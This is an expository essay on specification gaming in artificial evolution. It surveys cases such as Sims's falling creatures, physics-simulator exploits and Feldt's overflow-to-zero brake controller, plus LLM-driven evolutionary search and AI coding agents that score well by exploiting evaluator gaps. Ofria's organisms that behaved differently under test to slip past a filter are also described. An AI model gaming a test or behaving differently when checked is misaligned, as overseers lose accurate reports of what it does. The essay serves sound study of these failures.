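# Specification gaming in artificial evolution and what it shows about stronger search

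## How artificial evolution works and what counts as gaming it

Artificial evolution, or evolutionary computation, is a family of methods for finding programs, circuits, robot controllers or designs. A computer generates many candidates, scores each one automatically, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats this, often for hundreds or thousands of rounds. Engineers use it when a good answer is easy to recognise but hard to derive. For about three decades, practitioners have also reported specification gaming, in which candidates score well in a way nobody wanted, such as by exploiting a loophole in the scoring rule or a mistake in the simulator. Most of these reports are anecdotes, and they leave open whether stronger search produces more or worse gaming. Answering that question requires a fairly exact account of what the search does, what counts as gaming and what "stronger"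 means.

### The evolutionary loop

Evolution needs copying, variation and selection, none of which depends on biology. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from the field, describes how a computer does all three. The computer copies a data structure in memory, randomly changes some of its elements, and uses an automatic criterion to choose which structures to copy next. This criterion, the fitness function, turns a candidate's measured behaviour into a score. A simulator or test rig, with a good deal of ordinary code, usually does the measuring. The evaluator is the fitness function together with this simulator or rig and code.

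Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer (2021), in *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms*, illustrate the loop with strings of three bits. The target is 111 and the score is the number of ones, so a population of 010, 101 and 000 scores 1, 2 and 0. The program drops 000 and mates the other two by crossover, cutting both strings after the first bit and swapping the tails to get 001 and 110. Mutation then flips the last bit of 110, which produces the target.

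In a genetic algorithm, each candidate is a string, usually of fixed length. Genetic programming evolves programs, stored as trees of instructions or sets of rules, which can grow or shrink between generations. An evolution strategy works on a list of real numbers, such as the connection weights of a neural network. It scores many noisy copies of the list and shifts the list towards the copies that scored best.

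Suppose an engineer runs a modest search for a controller that makes a simulated four-legged robot walk. Each controller is a list of 20 numbers that set the timing and force of the joints, and the fitness function is the distance the robot covers in ten simulated seconds. The program generates 50 random lists and tries each one in the simulator. Most of the robots collapse, and a few shuffle half a metre. The program fills the next generation by holding 50 tournaments. In each one, it picks three controllers at random, copies the one with the highest score, and adds a little noise to some of the numbers in the copy. It then scores the 50 copies and repeats the process. One run lasts 100 generations, or 50 × 100 = 5,000 evaluations, after which the engineer takes the best controller. Twenty runs from different random starting points, or seeds, have a search budget of 100,000 evaluations.

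Selection works quickly at this size. A single controller that outscores all the others enters about three of the 50 tournaments and wins them. If its descendants were copied without changes, they would make up about 6 per cent of the next generation, then 17, 42, 81 and 99 per cent of the four after that. They would fill almost the whole population within five generations, whether the high score came from a good gait or from an error in the simulated floor.

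### Specification gaming and what it is not

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term in the usual way, as behaviour that meets the letter of an objective without bringing about the outcome its designer intended. One of its examples comes from reinforcement learning, a related method that trains an agent by trial and reward. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised the underside without stacking the block. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, calls the same failure in evolution "reward hacking" and distinguishes it from negative side effects. A cleaning robot that makes fresh messes and collects points for clearing them up has hacked its reward, whereas a robot that reaches its destination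 but breaks a vase on the way has caused a negative side effect. The general pattern, in which a measure stops tracking its target once people optimise it, is called Goodhart's law.

An exploit is a way of getting an undeserved high score from a particular evaluator. A genuine solution is a candidate that scores well because it does what the experimenter wanted.

Surprise is a poor guide to whether a solution games the objective. The Go program AlphaGo astonished human experts with move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, and the move was good. Lehman and colleagues counted a robot that walked on its elbows as a valid surprise. Krakovna and colleagues place desirable and undesirable novelties on a single spectrum and acknowledge that there is no objective way to divide it. The experimenter has to divide it by stating what they wanted, and that statement is most useful if they make it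 before seeing the winning solution.

Searches also fail by getting stuck. Vié and colleagues compare a population to hikers looking for the highest mountain in a country when each can see only the ground nearby. Hikers who have all gathered on a foothill have reached a local optimum, where every short step leads down even though higher peaks exist elsewhere. A robot that never gets beyond a shuffle is stuck in the same way. It walks badly and the evaluator correctly gives it a low score. Lehman points out that such failures can occur under an entirely correct objective. More search can free a stuck population, and so can diversity maintenance, meaning any rule that keeps the population from concentrating on one kind of candidate. An exploit with a high score, by contrast, stays on top until someone repairs the evaluator or a genuine solution outscores it.

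Overfitting is harder to separate from gaming, because an overfitted candidate's score also exaggerates what it can do. Evaluators often use a sample of cases to save time. Ferreira's *Gene Expression Programming* (2001), for example, scored candidates on a random sample of a problem's 2,048 possible inputs and redrew the sample every generation. If the sample had stayed fixed, a program could have come to fit those inputs and failed on the rest. Its misleading score would then have resulted from which inputs happened to be drawn. Running the same evaluator on newly drawn inputs usually distinguishes overfitting from gaming. An overfitted candidate's score drops, while an exploit's score holds up because the loophole is still there. However, a program that stores the answers to a fixed set of tests in a lookup table also fails on new ones, and most people would call that gaming.

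### Two hard cases

Lehman and colleagues classify both cases as unexpected but valid solutions. The original study of the first case gives some reason to doubt its classification.

In *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*, Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) bred small self-copying programs, or digital organisms, in a software world called Avida. Each organism had its own grid with a winding trail of food. It could sense only what was in the cell beneath it (food, a turn signal or empty ground). Its reward grew with every new trail cell it reached and shrank with every step off the trail. An organism could detect the end of the trail only by stepping past it, so the researchers thought the best possible result was one wasted step. They ran 50 populations of up to 3,600 organisms. In one of them, which ran for about 11,200 generations, an organism appeared that completed the right-turning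 trails with no wasted steps.

The organism was counting its steps. A loop in its code added one to a stored number at each step and ended when the number reached 128, a value the organism got by reading a position in its own code. This allowed 127 steps, which happened to be the number of steps after the third turn in the right-turning training trails.

Lehman and colleagues describe the organism as halting exactly at the trail's end, but in the original study's traces, it doubled back along right-turning trails before halting and still took the wasted step on left-turning trails. When the researchers lengthened a familiar right-turning trail, the organism turned around too soon. It took the first turn the wrong way on an unfamiliar left-turning trail, and on a long, unfamiliar right-turning trail it covered the whole path and then failed to reproduce.

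The counter is a genuine solution to the four trails used in training, but it is overfitted as a general trail-follower. It fails on new trails, and it relied on a regularity in trail length that the researchers had introduced by accident. The researchers wanted to study how the use of memory evolves, and a counter that nobody had selected for was a fine result for that purpose. Calling the counter "valid" is defensible given that aim but doubtful given the others.

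The other case is the multiplexer, a kind of switch. *Asynchronous Evolution of Deep Neural Network Architectures* (Liang, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2023) describes the 11-bit version in detail. Three address bits pick out one of eight data bits, and the output has to equal that data bit. For example, the address 110, which is binary for six, selects data bit 6. There are only 2<sup>11</sup> = 2,048 possible inputs, so a candidate function is easy to check, but the right one is hard to find among the 2<sup>2048</sup>, or roughly 10<sup>616</sup>, possible functions.

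Babak Hodjat ran a multiplexer problem on EC-Star, a platform that spreads genetic programming over many machines, and got rule sets that looked too small to be correct. *Tackling the Boolean Multiplexer Function Using a Highly Distributed Genetic Programming System* (Shahrzad and Hodjat, 2015) explains that EC-Star can score candidates on partial evidence, so a wrong answer might have slipped through. The experimenters expected to find a bug in the fitness calculation, but when they tested the small solution on every possible case, it got them all right.

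The explanation was the order in which the software evaluated the rules. Suppose the output should be A when two bits are both 1, and B otherwise. If each rule has to be true on its own and can only join conditions with "and", this takes three rules: one for A, one for B when the first bit is 0, and one for B when the second bit is 0. If the software tries the rules in order and stops at the first that applies, two rules are enough, because the rule for B comes after the rule for A and needs no conditions of its own.

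This is a genuine solution under the definition because the experimenters wanted correct outputs and got them. Someone who needed rules that would still work in different software could object, but nobody had asked for that. An exhaustive check confirmed that the solution was genuine, but most evaluators don't allow one. For example, nobody can test a walking robot on every possible floor. A study that counts exploits therefore needs a check separate from the evaluator, and its count can be no more reliable than that check.

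### Three quantities

"More gaming" can mean several things. Discovery probability is the chance that a search with a given budget finds at least one exploit. Winner share is the fraction of runs whose best-scoring candidate is an exploit. Severity is how far a candidate's score overstates its real performance.

These can move in opposite directions. Imagine an exploit that always scores 60 out of 100 and deserves 10:

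| | Usual best genuine score | Runs that find the exploit | Runs that the exploit wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 short runs | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 long runs | 90 | 60 | 5 |

Longer runs are three times as likely to find the exploit, but the winner share falls from 20 per cent to 5 because most of these runs find a genuine solution that scores higher. Severity stays at 50 points. If the exploit's score had no ceiling, no genuine solution could overtake it.

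*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports a severe exploit with a small winner share. The paper compares three search programs, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, in which a language model writes the new candidates. One task was to schedule 300 transactions, in three batches of 100, so that each batch finished as early as possible. The evaluator never checked that a schedule included every transaction. Each search program had 40 runs. EvoX's best candidate scheduled all 300 transactions and scored 4,386. OpenEvolve's best left out about 45 and scored 4,973, an advantage small enough to be mistaken for better engineering. AdaEvolve's best left out 297 and scored 21,277, more than four times the score of the best full schedule. Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs did this, a winner share of 5 per cent.

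Measuring severity requires some estimate of real performance. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) estimates this for AI agents that write software by using two sets of tests. The agent works with a visible set that checks features one at a time, and the researchers then run a hidden set that checks the same features in combination. They measure the gap between the two pass rates. They track both the average gap over the middle half of the results and the gap at the 90th percentile, because the worst cases can get worse while typical ones barely change. However, a large gap doesn't always indicate gaming, since a program can also have one because it is unfinished and its parts work separately but fail together.

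### Ways for a search to be stronger

The amount of search is roughly population size times the number of generations times the number of runs, and the same total has different effects depending on how the experimenter divides it among the three.

A larger population holds more variety at once, but each generation takes more time and computation. For example, according to *Boolean 11-Multiplexer Problem*, on the gene expression programming website, genetic programming failed on the 11-bit multiplexer with 500 candidates over 51 generations and solved it with 4,000. The comparison is rough because the two results come from different researchers and nobody reported how often the larger population succeeded.

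With more generations, a search can build on what it evolved earlier. In Grabowski and colleagues' experiment, the first pieces of the step counter appeared around generation 290, and the organism first completed the right-turning trails around generation 9,625. Some changes that later proved useful were slightly harmful when they arose. A thousand short runs would probably not have produced that organism. For the same reason, short runs would not find an exploit that needs several cooperating parts.

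Liang and colleagues describe running independent copies of the search and keeping only the best result as the simplest way to use many machines. Each added run starts afresh and doesn't affect the others, so the expected winner share stays the same, but the discovery probability of the whole set rises. At AdaEvolve's rate of two in 40, a single run has a 5 per cent chance of finding the extreme scheduling exploit, three runs have about a 14 per cent chance, and 40 have about an 87 per cent chance. Because the experimenter keeps the best result over all the runs, one exploit is enough to become the reported result. No split between runs and generations is best in every case. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, with about 800 candidates to spend on another scheduling task, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 steps and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22.

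Stronger selection doesn't require scoring more candidates. If the walking-robot search used tournaments of ten instead of three, a new leader's descendants would fill the population in about three generations instead of five. This would speed up the spread of good ideas and exploits equally, and leave rivals less time to improve. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), a companion study by the same team, reports a run on the transaction task in which the 69 best distinct programs all used the same exploit.

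Better variation makes each candidate more likely to succeed. A language model that reads the current program and proposes an edit draws on far more knowledge than a random bit flip, but it also takes more computation, so the number of candidates is no longer a fair measure of effort. The companion study counted tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. An evolved candidate used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the method and task, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for a program the model wrote from the task description alone.

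Improving the variation and searching for longer can affect gaming differently. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, agents built on more capable models had smaller gaps, on average, between their scores on visible and hidden tests. Additional search steps did not close the gap and in several settings widened it, especially in the worst cases.

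## Loopholes in the fitness function and errors in simulated physics

Some exploits work because the score rewards the wrong thing, and others because the simulator gets the physics wrong. Imagining the winning candidate built in the real world usually shows which is at fault. A tall creature that scores well by falling over would fall just as fast in the real world, so the fault is in the score, and more accurate physics would not stop the creature from winning. A creature that speeds through simulated water by twitching small parts of its body would hardly move in a real pool, so the fault is in the simulator.

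### Scores that reward the wrong thing

In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that exploited loopholes in the fitness function and others that exploited errors in the simulated physics. Their bodies were jointed blocks, small neural networks set the forces at the joints, and bodies and networks evolved together. The film *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) shows the successful creatures, along with outtakes of creatures that scored well in unexpected ways. Sims's published runs typically had populations of 300 and lasted 50 to 100 generations, or at most about 30,000 evaluations each.

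According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims first scored land creatures by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve limbs or snake-like movement. Instead, they evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving. Height helped because a uniform column that topples without sliding moves its centre of mass sideways by half its height. Without any joint moving, each extra metre of height adds roughly five centimetres per second to the ten-second average.

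Sims fixed this by letting the creatures fall before the test began. The simulation first ran without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had settled at its lowest stable height. Sims built similar precautions into the other scores. The swimming score used the greatest distance from the starting point, so swimming in circles earned little. It also gave extra weight to speed late in the test, so a single push at the start was not enough.

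Simulated two-legged robots often throw themselves forward and fall when they are scored only on distance. Lehman uses Sims's tall creatures as the representative example of a problem that nearly every practitioner has encountered.

Peter Krčah had the same trouble with jumping. *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (Krčah, 2008) describes a system modelled on Sims's, with jumping as one of its four tasks. In the early experiments that Lehman and colleagues recount, a creature's score was the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but occasionally it produced a motionless tower whose centre of gravity was high from the start. The first attempt to fix this made the problem worse.

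Krčah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, so a tower standing still earned nothing. Some of the new winners were extremely tall, though, and seemed to jump nearly ten times as high as before. They had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. When the test began, they kicked their foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. A tall body could therefore still earn a high score.

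Krčah found this out by watching the creatures, since the scores alone looked like progress. Sims scored jumping by the greatest height reached by the creature's lowest part. If "lowest part" means whichever part is lowest at each moment, a somersault scores much less, because the head comes down as the foot goes up.

A loophole can also lie in the test cases. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn new things without forgetting old ones. Each network had to learn during its lifetime which items were food and which were poison. The researchers reassigned the items at random every generation so that networks could not evolve with the answers built in.

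In an early version, food and poison always alternated. High-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they could sense, including which item was in front of them. They could score well by skipping the next item after a reward and eating otherwise. A network that does this makes at most one mistake, when the sequence begins with poison.

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune fixed this by shuffling the items. In their published experiment, *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (2015), each network received two foods and two poisons a day in random order. The old rule would then be right about 54 per cent of the time. That is slightly better than chance because, once a food has appeared, two of the three items left that day are poison.

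Whether the next case counts as an exploit depends on what the designers wanted. In 1990 an international conference on lens design set its participants a puzzle called the monochromatic quartet. Lambda Research's *MQUARTET.LEN* lists the requirements as a focal length of 100 mm, a speed of f/3, a field of 15 degrees and four elements of a single type of glass. The top five of the 44 entries were essentially the same design, so people speculated that it was the best possible.

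*Human-Competitive Lens System Design with Evolution Strategies* (Gagné, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2007) reports an evolved lens that beat the best human design, with a blur spot of 0.00167 mm against 0.00218 mm. The evolved lens was also 23 metres long, 230 times its focal length. Lehman and colleagues describe one element as more than 20 metres thick, which is consistent with that length, but they also say the evolved design was better by a factor of two. The 2007 figures show an improvement of 23 per cent.

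Gagné and colleagues entered the lens in a contest for results that rival human work, as evidence that the experts of 1990 had not found the optimum. It was a genuine solution for that purpose, since it met the specification and had the smaller blur, but for anyone who wanted a lens to use, it exploited a specification that allowed any length. A second evolution strategy in the same study produced a lens that resembled one of the human entries and would have ranked in the middle of the field.

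Marc Schoenauer's work in geophysics had a similar problem. The search inferred underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions, and a standard criterion scored each layout by how the waves lined up. The search found layouts with very high scores, but an expert rejected them on sight as chaotic piles of many-sided rocks. Nobody had thought to make the score rule out such unrealistic arrangements.

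### Ofria's three filters

Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms adapt to high mutation rates, but his experiment needed two fixes before it worked. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster and so copy themselves faster. Ofria wanted to prevent gains in copying speed so that any adaptation to the mutations themselves would stand out.

Whenever a mutation occurred, the original filter paused the system, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves whenever those inputs appeared. This let them pass the test and still copy themselves faster everywhere else.

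Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This removed the cue and helped, but copying rates still rose because organisms evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performs a task half the time has a 50 per cent chance of looking slow in the test. If it passes, it and its unmutated descendants can benefit from the task without being tested again.

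Repeating the test would have been less effective against organisms that rarely perform the task. An organism passes a test by not performing the task, so one that performs it half the time would pass ten independent tests about once in 1,000 attempts, while one that performs it a tenth of the time would pass all ten about 35 per cent of the time. Larger searches also produce more mutants, any of which could get past the filter.

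Ofria finally fixed the problem by dropping the separate test. He tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and deleted, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Organisms no longer benefited from behaving differently under test, because the system measured their speed in the same environment where copying faster gave them an advantage.

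### Errors in simulated physics

Sims's swimmers exploited an error in how the simulator advanced time. A physics simulator computes positions and velocities at intervals called time steps. Lehman and colleagues report that Sims's first simulator used the simplest way of doing this, Euler's method. In its explicit form, this method computes the next position from the current velocity, and the next velocity from the current force, as if velocity and force stayed constant during the step. It worked well for ordinary movement, but errors built up when parts moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, which pushed them through the water at impossible speeds.

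A weight on a spring, with no friction, shows where the extra energy comes from. Let its position be x, its velocity v, and its angular frequency ω, so that its acceleration is −ω²x. With a time step of h, explicit Euler gives:

new x = x + hv

new v = v − hω²x

The energy per unit of mass is ½(v² + ω²x²), and in reality it never changes. Putting the new values into this formula produces two cross terms, −2hω²xv and +2hω²xv, which cancel. What remains is:

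new energy = (1 + ω²h²) × old energy

The simulated weight therefore gains energy at every step, wherever it is in its swing. Over ten simulated seconds the gain compounds as follows:

| ω (radians per second) | Time for one swing | Energy multiplied by, with h = 0.01 s | Energy multiplied by, with h = 0.001 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 s | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 2.1 s | 2.5 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 1.3 s | 12 | 1.3 |
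| 10 | 0.63 s | 21,000 | 2.7 |

The growth is roughly exponential in ω²h multiplied by the total time, so swinging ten times as fast makes the exponent 100 times as large. A shorter step reduces the error but takes proportionally more computation.

Water resistance would have helped hide the problem. If drag slows the weight at a rate c, the factor per step becomes about 1 − ch + ω²h², and the energy grows only when ω² exceeds c/h. With a drag rate of 0.5 per second and a step of 0.01 seconds, the threshold is about seven radians per second, or slightly more than one swing per second. Slower movements die away, much as they should, while faster ones gain energy. An experimenter who checked the simulator with a few slowly paddling shapes would have seen nothing wrong.

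A swimming creature is more complicated than a weight on a spring, so the table illustrates the mechanism rather than reconstructing Sims's runs. The formula suggests that this exploit could worsen with further search, since each increase in twitching speed would bring a larger gain. Small parts were probably well suited to the exploit. In the published system, muscle strength grew with a part's cross-section while its mass grew with its volume, so small parts could accelerate faster.

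Sims's published simulator used a more accurate method, a fourth-order Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg scheme, which estimates its error and adjusts the step size accordingly. The classic fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, with ω at 10 and a step of 0.01 seconds, changes the weight's energy by only about 0.001 per cent in ten seconds.

The jumping creatures exploited a different bug, in the code that handled collisions. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way, the bug threw it into the air.

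Nick Cheney and colleagues met another time-step problem when they evolved soft robots made of many small cells. To save computation, their simulator estimated how short a time step each robot needed, treating robots with more cells as less stable and giving them shorter steps. The robots therefore evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them long time steps. During a long step, the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the contact and pushed them back out. The push supplied energy that the robot had not spent, and the robot moved quickly across the floor by vibrating.

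The size of the time step matters a lot here too. A cell moving down at speed v can sink as far as vh in one step of length h. If the corrective push acts like a spring, the energy it supplies grows with the square of that depth, so doubling the step can quadruple the energy. The robots' body plans also determined how accurately the simulator tested them, so selection could favour bodies that it tested less accurately. Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how they calculated the step.

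Commercial software had similar faults. In NERO, a 2005 video game, players train robots that evolve during play, and can put up walls to teach them to go around obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls. The cause was a little-known bug in the game engine, Torque, and the developers had to work around it. Taylor and Massey, who rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs, also pointed out deficiencies in off-the-shelf physics engines in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*.

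William Punch and a group of physicists searched for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow molecules called buckyballs. Their fitness function was the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search returned an arrangement with very low energy in which all the atoms sat on the same point. Lehman and colleagues group this case with the long lens, as a problem with too few constraints. It fits equally well with the errors in physics, because real atoms cannot do this and the model gave the wrong energy for it.

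A model can be accurate at normal distances and badly wrong at very short ones. The Buckingham potential, a standard formula for the energy of two atoms, combines a repulsion that levels off at short range with an attraction proportional to 1/r⁶, where r is the distance between them. As r approaches zero, the attraction dominates and the energy falls without limit. This causes no problems in a simulation that starts from a sensible arrangement, because the atoms never get that close, but an evolutionary search can produce any arrangement. Lehman and colleagues do not say which formula Punch's collaborators used. After the physicists changed their model to rule out overlapping atoms, the next search found low energies that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

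### Whether the loophole is easier to reach than the goal

Lehman and colleagues argue that exploiting a loophole is often "functionally simpler" than doing what the experimenter wanted. Several of these winners support that claim. The falling creatures needed no control over their joints, the networks that relied on alternation needed hardly any connections, and the vibrating robots had only a few cells. Evolved program repair has produced similar cases, such as a sorting program that passed its tests by always returning an empty list.

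However, a simple exploit may still be hard to reach. Evolution works by small changes, so an exploit is easier to reach if the score rises along the way. Sims's fallers had an easy path because every bit of extra height made them slightly faster. A walking creature has to coordinate several joints, and a partly evolved gait may not raise its score at all.

Krčah's first experiments are evidence against the claim. If a creature 15 cm tall has its centre of gravity halfway up and jumps 7 cm, its score is about 15 cm. A uniform tower about 30 cm tall gets the same score without moving, and a taller one gets more. Growing into a tower is about as simple as an exploit can be, yet most runs produced jumpers. Ofria's organisms also fit the claim poorly, because they needed code that tied their copying to particular inputs, and their copying rates stayed level for some time before rising.

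The anecdotes also leave open why an exploit won. It may have won mainly because the search was more likely to find it before any genuine solution, or the search may have found both and kept the exploit because it scored higher. Telling these cases apart requires knowing when each kind of candidate first appeared and what it scored, and Lehman and colleagues rarely report either.

### What the patched searches found

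Evolution often found genuine solutions once the exploit was removed. After Sims's repairs, runs of at most 100 generations produced creatures that walked with lizard-like gaits, moved like inchworms or hopped. The swimmers included simple paddlers and tail-waggers, some with pairs of flippers, and long creatures that swam like snakes. Sims was surprised by how many of the successful walkers were simple creatures that shuffled or hobbled quite fast, so the goal had not been especially difficult. In NERO, the robots went around the walls after the developers fixed the bug.

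The clearest evidence comes from Ellefsen and colleagues, because they tested what the networks had learned. They ran evolution for 20,000 generations, then tested the final networks in 80 random environments. The seasons alternated between summer and winter, each with its own foods and poisons, so a network that remembered last summer did not have to taste everything again. Networks did best when selection also favoured fewer connections, learning faster in their first summer and winter and performing better over the following years. Sparse wiring, which had been a sign of the exploit in the early version, was associated with better learning in this one.

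Other patches were less successful. Punch's collaborators gave up after one, and Lehman and colleagues do not report that Krčah ever found a jumping score that worked. Successful patches may also hide how common exploits are. Lehman notes that experimenters working in simulation often revise a fitness function many times before they settle on one, which takes only time and computation. A published experiment may therefore look free of exploits because its authors removed them beforehand, and few authors say how many attempts this took.

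A search whose loopholes have been patched can also meet every stated requirement and still miss one that nobody stated. After the 23-metre lens, Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens for a real imaging system that had to be under 44 mm long. They measured blur by the diameter of the circle that held 75 per cent of the light from a point. The largest diameter was 11.7 micrometres for the evolved lens and 33.3 micrometres for the design that experts had produced in about 40 hours.

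Thibault, Gagné and colleagues (2005), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Applied to Lens Design*, then simulated manufacturing 20 copies of each lens, with small random errors in the shape, thickness and position of the glass. The blur spot grew by an average of 300 per cent in the experts' lens and 850 per cent in the evolved one. Nine out of ten copies of the experts' design would have a spot smaller than 32 micrometres, compared with 63 for the evolved design, which had been the sharper of the two without these errors. The evolved lens's score was legitimate, but it assumed perfect manufacture. Thibault and colleagues suggested adding manufacturing tolerances to the search as a further objective.

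## Numerical overflow, crashes and scores without a limit

A simulator can use the right equations and still produce a false score, because the computer running it can fail to store a number or run out of memory. The failure becomes an exploit when the evaluator records it as a success. For example, one evolved program deleted the files containing the correct answers and got full marks.

### Feldt's aircraft brake

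In 1997 Robert Feldt, a software engineering researcher in Sweden, used genetic programming to evolve controllers that bring landing aircraft to a stop. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes a runway, although Lehman and colleagues set the story on an aircraft carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums of tape, and the controller sets a new brake pressure for every ten metres of cable that runs out.

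The task is hard because the controller doesn't know the aircraft's mass. It receives measurements such as the length of cable unwound and the speed of the drums. *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (Feldt, 2002) gives the target stopping distance as 275 metres. Stopping a 4,000 kg aircraft steadily from 100 metres per second within that distance takes a force of about 73 kilonewtons (kN), while the heaviest aircraft allowed at that speed needs about 320 kN. Applying 320 kN to the light aircraft would decelerate it at about 8 g, above the pilot's limit of 2.8 g.

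Feldt's score was a sum of penalties, so lower was better and a perfect control program scored zero. A program received a penalty if the aircraft ran past 335 metres, if the force in the cable exceeded 360 kN, if the pilot's deceleration exceeded 2.8 g, or if the force on the hook exceeded what the airframe could bear. In the published runs, 25 simulated landings determined each program's score.

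Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but according to Lehman and colleagues, nearly perfect controllers appeared "almost immediately", even for heavy bombers. Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. The controllers braked so violently that the force on the hook became too large for the computer to store. The calculation overflowed and sometimes returned zero, which the evaluator scored as a perfectly gentle landing.

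The later, published runs suggest how suspicious such early success was. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) gives the settings as 1,000 programs, 200 generations and tournaments of five. At those settings, the 80 runs in the 1998 paper scored about 16 million candidates over five days. Feldt tested the best program from each run on 10,000 landings. On average these programs failed 13 per cent of the landings, and the most successful one failed 392.

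Those 10,000 landings used the same simulator as the search, so they would not have exposed a fault in it. Feldt wanted to evolve several different programs for the same job so that a majority vote could mask any one program's mistakes. Voting does not protect against an error in the evaluator, because all the programs evolved under it. Feldt calls the evaluation environment "a single point of failure" for this reason.

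### How an enormous force can become zero

Lehman and colleagues call the case a floating-point overflow and attribute the zero to numbers that "roll over" when they get too large. But standard floating-point numbers go to infinity when they overflow, rather than rolling over as integers do.

A 16-bit counter can hold whole numbers from 0 to 65,535. Past that it starts again from 0, so it stores the remainder after division by 65,536. For example, it stores 70,000 as 4,464. It would store a force of 360,000 newtons, the limit for Feldt's cable, as 32,320.

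A standard 64-bit floating-point number can be as large as about 1.8 × 10<sup>308</sup>, and anything much larger becomes infinity. Infinity is above every limit, so on its own it would have earned Feldt's controllers a penalty. The overflow helps a controller only if a later step turns infinity into something harmless:

| What the code does with the infinite force | Result | Is the result above 360,000? |
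|---|---|---|
| Uses it directly | infinity | yes |
| Divides 1 by it | 0 | no |
| Subtracts another infinity from it | "not a number" | no |
| Subtracts another infinity, then converts to an integer in Java | 0 | no |

NaN, or "not a number", is a value that stands for an undefined result. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so an evaluator that adds a penalty only when the force is above the limit adds no penalty when the force is NaN.

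Feldt's evolved programs calculated in floating point, and Feldt had ported the simulator from C to Java, so the error could have arisen in several ways. Another possibility is that it arose in C, where converting an oversized floating-point number to a 32-bit integer on an Intel processor typically gives −2,147,483,648. The last 16 bits of that number are all zeros, so storing it in 16 bits gives exactly 0.

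Simple integer rollover fits the story less well than overflow to infinity, which behaves the same way every time. Rollover can turn a large number into almost any remainder, and only one in 65,536 is exactly 0. A controller would have needed a harmless remainder in landing after landing, and a search is unlikely to find such a controller at once. The exact cause is uncertain, however, because Lehman and colleagues don't give the faulty calculation and Feldt's 1999 paper doesn't mention the overflow.

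An aircraft that meets no force doesn't stop, and the published score penalised overruns heavily, so another detail is missing from the account. Either the simulator stopped the aircraft with the real force but calculated the score from a corrupted copy of that force, or the 1997 score was more lenient about overruns.

Programs could easily produce enormous numbers. In half of the published settings, they could use the exponential function, and applying it twice to 7 gives a result too large for 64 bits. A random program can contain that expression in the first generation, whereas a good controller has to work out the aircraft's mass from how the drums slow down.

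### The tic-tac-toe player

An exponential function also contributed to a 1997 case in a graduate class that Risto Miikkulainen taught at the University of Texas at Austin. The final project was a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Most students wrote programs that searched through possible moves, but one entry was an evolved neural network based on an earlier system for playing Othello.

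A network for Othello can have one output for each of the 64 squares, but this is impossible on an infinite board. The student's network instead output the coordinates of its move, using units with an exponential activation function. Such a unit adds up its weighted inputs and raises e, about 2.718, to the power of the total. A total of 3 gives a coordinate of about 20, and a total of 10 gives about 22,000. With a linear unit, the same change in the weights would have moved the coordinate only from 3 to 10. The encoding let the network choose both nearby and distant squares, but it also meant that a few mutations could produce an extremely distant move.

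Networks that opened with a very distant move won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the new move, ran out of memory and crashed, and so forfeited the match. If an opponent stored the board as a square grid with one byte per cell, a move 22,000 squares away both horizontally and vertically would need about 485 megabytes, far more than most computers had in 1997. A program that stored only the occupied squares would have been unaffected.

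Lehman and colleagues call these moves "non-existent", but they were arguably legal on an infinite board. If the aim was to win the tournament under its rules, the network was a genuine solution and its opponents were faulty. But a class project on artificial intelligence was presumably meant to reward playing five-in-a-row well, and by that standard the network was an exploit.

### Scores with and without a ceiling

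Both exploits earned scores that had a limit. A controller in Feldt's experiment could not do better than zero penalty, and a tic-tac-toe player could not do better than winning every game. An exploit can at most tie with a perfect genuine solution when the score is bounded, but it can beat every genuine solution by any factor when the score is unbounded. For example, the scheduling program that placed 3 of 300 transactions scored more than four times as much as the best full schedule. The largest number a computer can store does not set such a limit, because a counter may roll over, as the score does in some Atari games.

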